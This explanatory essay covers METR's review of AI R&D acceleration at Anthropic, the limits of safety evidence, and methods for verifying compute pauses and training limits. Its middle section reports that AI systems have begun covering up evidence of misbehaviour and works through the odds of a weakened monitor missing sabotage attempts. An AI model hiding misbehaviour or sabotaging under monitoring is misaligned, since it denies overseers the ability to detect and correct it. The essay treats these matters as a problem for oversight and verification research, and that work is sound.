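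METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was about double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the team agreed with the estimate, but it covers only well-specified tasks. A model may get better at tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers without improving as much at deciding which research to do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding without this qualification, as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

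Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

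Access to unreleased models made a difference. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably attribute the change to a single jump with Claude Mythos, after which progress returned to normal. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. METR also learned when each internal model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the released ones.

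METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

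The 80% matters because one test for Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Its current pace is about 1.7 times that, which is short of double. If the pace has tripled and AI's share is the same, the ratio is about 2.1. This calculation is rough and uses two uncertain numbers, but it shows why a reviewer might hesitate to declare the threshold met.

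Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal reading of the assessment, as writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. In its formal review, METR said only that this was plausible for the mid-July models.

METR also judged that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. The report said the factor was below two, but METR had calculated 1.97 from the private version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording may have been literally true, but a reader would naturally have assumed a figure further below the threshold.

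Of the three verdicts, this one comes closest to showing whether Anthropic kept its promises, because several of them depend on when it meets the threshold. METR did not find that Anthropic had broken its policy. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but the review deserves little credit for this because the company had already warned investors that it might happen soon.

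### What readers can check after the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

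| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast | The method, and how other assumptions change the result | The scores of unreleased models, on benchmarks that are mostly private |
| The overall pace has about doubled | Whether the benchmark results are consistent with it | The internal evidence that METR considered alongside them |
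| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | What staff said in polls and in the published parts of interviews | Much of the evidence for and against other causes |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration | Very little | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| The August report understated the acceleration | Anthropic's public wording, and METR's figure of 1.97 | The private report, and the indicator behind the figure |

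A reader can therefore criticise the benchmark analysis in detail, but little of the rest. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even a reader who saw everything might not have been able to settle the matter. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them.

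Anthropic said the redacted details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also called the details commercially sensitive. The safety argument is serious, since a company that fears a race shouldn't publish methods that would help its competitors move faster. But the argument applies most strongly to the most informative evidence, because the best proof that a company has found a way to speed up AI research may well be a description of how it did so. This trigger will therefore probably always be harder for the public to check than, say, a threshold for biological weapons knowledge that the company measures with a secret test and reports as a score.

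The October and November reviews suggest that reviewers with more access may be able to publish less of what they see. METR published the October review without redactions, but it had read only one document. For the November review, it saw much more material and could publish a much smaller share of it. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the four-company pilot seems to have drawn on internal information with few important redactions.

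Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see METR's full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator could also read it and publish only whether it agreed with METR. That would help most if the second team had no ties to METR and did its own analysis before seeing METR's conclusion. If both teams relied on the same flawed benchmark scores, they would probably agree and both be wrong.

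METR's disclosure of how much it left out is still very useful. Without it, readers might have assumed that the published benchmark analysis was the whole case and judged the finding weaker than METR believed it was. Readers also know that the team was not unanimous.

### Whether anyone can show that a model is safe

No review so far has established that a frontier model is safe in the ordinary sense of the word. METR's October review comes closest, but its reassuring conclusions rest mainly on what the models could not yet do.

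Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready for anything stronger and worries that talk of verifying and auditing safety is premature. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. They often can't tell whether a model does well on an alignment benchmark because it is well behaved or because training taught it to do well on the benchmark.

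This is a stronger objection to certifying a model as safe than to checking a company's promises. An auditor needs no theory of alignment to establish that a company ran the tests it promised and stopped a model when it said it would. Judging whether those tests were enough takes more expertise, but reviewers can still point out plain defects, as METR did with the survey of 16 people. The danger is that a company advertises one of these easier findings as if it showed that the model is safe.

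The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening. This also weakens some of the evidence for safety, because much of the case for trusting a model is that no one has caught it doing anything seriously wrong, and that means less when detection is weaker. If a monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts, and catches each one independently of the others, a model that makes three attempts has a 0.1% chance of getting away with all of them. If the monitor catches only half, the chance is 12.5%.

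The record of what a model did may also become less reliable. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as their most critical security systems. That month, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low without relying much on the monitoring, because it thought the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer assessing a much stronger model won't be able to give that reason, and will need better monitoring than either METR or the institute has found so far.

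## Checking that a pause or limit is being kept

An auditor can check whether a company has published a risk report by asking to see it. A promise to pause training is harder to check, because the company is promising that something won't happen. Every chip in one data centre could be idle while the company trains the model at another site. Busy chips wouldn't prove that the company had broken its promise either, since they look much the same from the outside whether they are running a model for customers or training the next one.

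### Why a pause leaves so little to inspect

Testing the company's public products does little to show whether it is keeping to a pause or limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests miss any model the company uses only internally. A dishonest company might also recognise the tester and behave differently, and even honest answers reveal little about how the company trained the model.

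They say a checker has to establish four things: that the company has described its declared computing jobs accurately, that those jobs follow the rules, that the declared data centres run nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. Checking declared jobs resembles an ordinary audit, but ruling out other jobs and sites means proving a negative.

A company that meant to cheat would choose whichever breach was hardest to detect. If a checker would catch 95% of false job descriptions but only 20% of hidden sites, the company would hide a site and face a 20% risk of being caught. That is well below the 50% chance that made pausing worthwhile in the simple two-company game.

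*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed how the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom govern AI compute. All three relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues wrote for governments that want to check each other's large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, so a cheat who gets past one may still be caught by another.

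| Layer | What it observes | What has to be in place | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code, data and models each chip runs | Chips that accept only approved system software and sign records of their work | Limited versions on sale, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Devices on the cables that both sides have inspected, and a secure place to analyse the data | Designs exist; the strongest need new hardware |
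| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Sensors on chips or racks, and trusted chips that rerun samples of the work | Several technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Confidential channels, protection and perhaps rewards | Ready now |
| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | A right to question staff on agreed subjects | Ready now |
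| National intelligence | Communications, purchases, human sources | An intelligence agency with access to the target | In use for other weapons; effectiveness here unclear |

Chip features offer the fullest view. A chip could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model, so the checker wouldn't have to infer this from outside. But the company being checked has physical control of the chips, and chip security has a mixed record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

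Some chips already count their own operations, but Ansari notes that chipmakers designed these counters for debugging, so the counts are weak evidence if a chip's owner wants to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they could not help verify a pause before about 2032.

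Network taps don't require trusting the AI chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records all data entering or leaving a data centre. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A tap at the edge is meant to stop the company from getting the results of a hidden job out over the network. It doesn't record what happens inside the data centre, so it can't directly stop the job itself. Tapping all the traffic between chips would show more, but chip makers would have to redesign some of their hardware.

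A checker can use analog sensors to compare the electricity the chips use with what the declared jobs should need. The checker can also rerun random pieces of a training run on trusted chips to see whether the results match. But the sensors are imprecise. If a company has 100,000 chips and the sensors are accurate to within 5%, the margin of error is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could do a substantial amount of training in a month. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power and network signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against companies that try to disguise their work.

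The layers that depend on people need little new technology, but they are stronger when more people know about a training run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret run, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. These layers therefore get weaker when AI takes over engineering work, because fewer people know about a run, and when staff are afraid to speak.

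Interviews can catch people who would never volunteer information about a violation, because a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent, but they work badly against a few well-prepared liars. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the target's cooperation, so they are useful against secret projects. However, they usually can't show their evidence to outsiders, so a rival company or the public would have to trust the agencies' conclusions.

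### What a company could accept now

A company that wanted to prove it was keeping a promise could protect whistleblowers and allow interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates these human sources as feasible in less than a year.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking limits on AI research, several of which suit a company that has agreed to be checked. At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is happening. The company could also register research plans in advance, keep records for inspectors, and let an AI system search its code and experiment logs for breaches. Signed statements take little effort, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent cheat. Their main value may be that several people would have to either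 refuse to sign or lie in writing.

Cloud providers' billing systems are another source of evidence. Ansari notes that they already record which type of chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips take up. A company could tell its provider to send these figures straight to the evaluator, so that a false declaration would need the provider's help. This would not cover chips the company owns, and some providers own shares in their AI customers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. The provider's figures would still be better evidence than figures from the company's own finance department.

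A company could also volunteer one data centre for a trial of network taps or sensors. It couldn't carry out the other checks alone, because only chip makers can build secure counters into new chips, and governments would have to provide the intelligence work and the legal power to search undeclared sites.

### Counting compute and tracking chips

The most detailed attempt to combine these methods is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

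An example shows how strict this is. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, and suppose a training run uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in several proposals, and they differ by a factor of 1,000.

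| Training compute | What it would trigger | How long the example cluster takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring under the MIRI draft | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | The MIRI draft's separate limit on training after pretraining | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The MIRI draft's ban | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | A ban in another proposal, and a licence in two more | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | A ban in the two proposals that start licensing at 10²⁵ | Almost 8 years |

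The MIRI ban would have stopped models that were already public when the draft appeared, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, however, would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, since the company has disclosed that they took less than 10²⁶.

A checker who knew only the number of chips and the days they ran would have to guess how much of their capacity was used. At 20% use, the example run comes to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60%, about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Chips also do about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers. An agreement therefore has to specify which operations count and how to measure use. Otherwise, a company and a checker could disagree about whether a run exceeded the limit, even if both were honest.

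Counting compute is useful only if the checker knows where the chips are. The MIRI draft would have governments locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies are involved in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remaining 4.5 million is also traceable, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 of the clusters in the example.

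Scher and colleagues have considerable doubts about their own plan. They write that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that it is hard to predict how well the verification would work. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring powers. In November 2025, they believed the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but they expected delay to weaken it.

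Like any fixed compute limit, the ban would have to tighten as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which would bring the limit down to about 4 × 10²² after three years. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for such limits: training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the limit must not be dangerous. Better methods of training across many small sites threaten the first condition, and more efficient training threatens the second.

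### Looking for sites nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100 chips. The cooling equipment is the main sign. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that satellites could miss a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

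Electricity records may extend the search to much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, roughly as much as 20 American households. A site that size with its own meter would stand out because most businesses use much less power at night. Some sites would escape this check, so Parshall also estimates how many random inspections the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within two years.

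| Size of the hidden training run | 16-chip sites it would need | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | About 270 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. On less favourable assumptions about where the chips might be, the estimates rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 inspections. All the estimates hold only if inspectors recognise every site they visit. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

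Random inspections look much less able to enforce the MIRI limit, the strictest of the compute limits. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only one or two such sites among roughly 235,000 candidates, so inspectors would have to visit most of the candidates.

Searches for stolen electricity in British Columbia provide some evidence. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates each used about as much power as 16 chips. The electricity company cut the theft by more than 80%. But stolen power leaves a gap between what the grid supplies and what customers pay for, and a site that paid its bills would not.

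An AI company can't prove by itself that it has no secret site, but it can make one less likely by letting an evaluator compare its chip purchases, rentals and electricity bills with an inventory of its data centres. If the company has 5,000 chips on its books that nobody can find, the evaluator has reason to investigate even without satellite images.

### Checking a random sample of jobs

Once a checker has a list of everything the known chips did, checking a fairly small random sample can reveal false entries. If a company describes 1% of its jobs falsely, for example by listing a training job as customer service, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 checks have a 95% chance, the same as in an audit of access logs. These chances are almost the same whether the list has 100,000 jobs or 100 million. Rarer cheating requires a larger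 sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that detecting a false rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence takes about 3,200 checks.

All of this assumes that the list is complete. If a company with 10,000 jobs leaves 100 off, the checker could examine all 9,900 that remain and find nothing wrong. The checker needs either a list that the company didn't write alone, such as a network tap's log, or a total to compare the company's list with, such as the electricity the chips used.

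Jobs also vary widely in size, and one large training run could break a promise on its own. If that run is a single entry among 10,000, a random check of 300 entries has only a 3% chance of including it. A checker can improve those odds by sampling hours of chip time instead of entries. If the run used 20% of all the chip time, 14 random picks would have about a 96% chance of including it. Detecting many small breaches would still require the larger sample of jobs, so a good plan would use both methods.

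### What counting compute misses

Progress in AI also comes from better methods, and researchers can discover many of them with very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. That is about 10²¹ FLOP in total operations, a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring. The cluster in the example could perform that many operations in about four minutes.

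A company could therefore stop all large training runs and still build up the overhang that Larsen and colleagues warned about. This loophole is limited because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale uses enough compute to be detected. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of large training runs for methods nobody had used before, which would reveal secret research once the company tried to use it. During a voluntary pause, an evaluator could record the company's methods on the first day and compare them with those in its first training run after the pause.

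Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because a company can divide it into many runs. Suppose a rule limits each run to 10²³ FLOP and a company trains the same model in 50 runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP. No run breaks the rule, but together they use 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit could instead apply to all the training a model and its predecessors have had. That would require records of which model came from which, and a decision about what to count when a company trains one model on another's output. Reinforcement learning is also harder to monitor because the model spends much of it attempting tasks, which looks similar to ordinary use.

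Research by AI agents may be the hardest gap to close. A company could pause training while thousands of copies of its existing model worked on designing the next one. Those copies would run on chips that are allowed to run models, so a count of training compute would not include their work. Scher argues that once AI can do most of this research, a secret project needs only chips and no longer has to recruit scarce experts, who might reveal it.

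Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security research, so a checker would have to distinguish that research from work meant to make the next model more capable. A power meter can't do this, and sometimes a person couldn't either. The checker would have to see what staff asked the model to do. Scher suggests automatic classifiers that search prompts and outputs for forbidden research, with humans reviewing only what they flag. Companies already use similar classifiers to catch misuse by customers, but proving to an outsider that the classifier saw everything is much harder. Reading an AI agent's every message does raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers.

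### Checking without taking trade secrets

Companies are often most reluctant to share the records that a checker needs. An evaluator with the training code and data could verify almost anything, but a single leak could give a competitor years of work. Human auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, but they would still know what they had read.

Cankaya and colleagues get around this with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. Their check works in four steps:

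1. The tap calculates a hash of all data that enters or leaves the data centre and sends only the hashes to the checker.
2. The company keeps the original data.
3. Later, the checker picks some hashes at random, and the company must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility confirms that the data fits the hash, repeats the job and reports whether the company described it truthfully.

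The company can't change its account afterwards, because altered data would no longer match the hashes. The checker never sees the data. The company can also watch the cable that carries the hashes to make sure the device isn't sending anything else. AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice, so the facility has to allow small differences, which leave a little room for cheating. The company also has to store a great deal of data for as long as the agreement requires.

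Other designs rely on secure areas inside ordinary processors. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check additional training on a private model. The method uses hashes to confirm that the records are unchanged, then repeats small blocks of the training in secure hardware. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes a system for confirming which program produced an output, with almost no loss of speed. Both have the weaknesses of the hardware they run on.

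Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are still too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters. It proposes checking a few random steps of the calculation instead, which is much faster but gives statistical confidence rather than certainty.

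Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have already tried one of these methods, confidential testing, on a small scale. Baker and colleagues also suggest using AI auditors, which could investigate as flexibly as a person and then have their memory wiped. They doubt that AI is reliable enough for this yet, and a company would also have to confirm that the auditor wasn't favouring the model it was checking.

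The designers must also choose how much of the checking method to reveal. If they publish it, outsiders can find its faults and the company can check that the device isn't spying on it, but a company that wants to cheat can study it too. Baker and colleagues lean towards publishing some checks and keeping others secret. The device's design seems the best candidate for publication, since no company should have to install hardware it can't examine. There is good reason to hide the exact signals that the evaluator would treat as suspicious. Random sampling largely avoids the conflict, because a company can know every detail of the method and still not know which jobs the checker will pick.

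Publishing only "pass" or "fail" protects secrets well, but the public must then trust whoever ran the test, as METR's readers had to do with its redacted evidence. Publishing the sample size too would help. If an evaluator reports that 300 jobs chosen at random from a complete list all passed, readers can be 95% confident that the company misdescribed no more than about 1% of the jobs on the list, without learning what any of them were.
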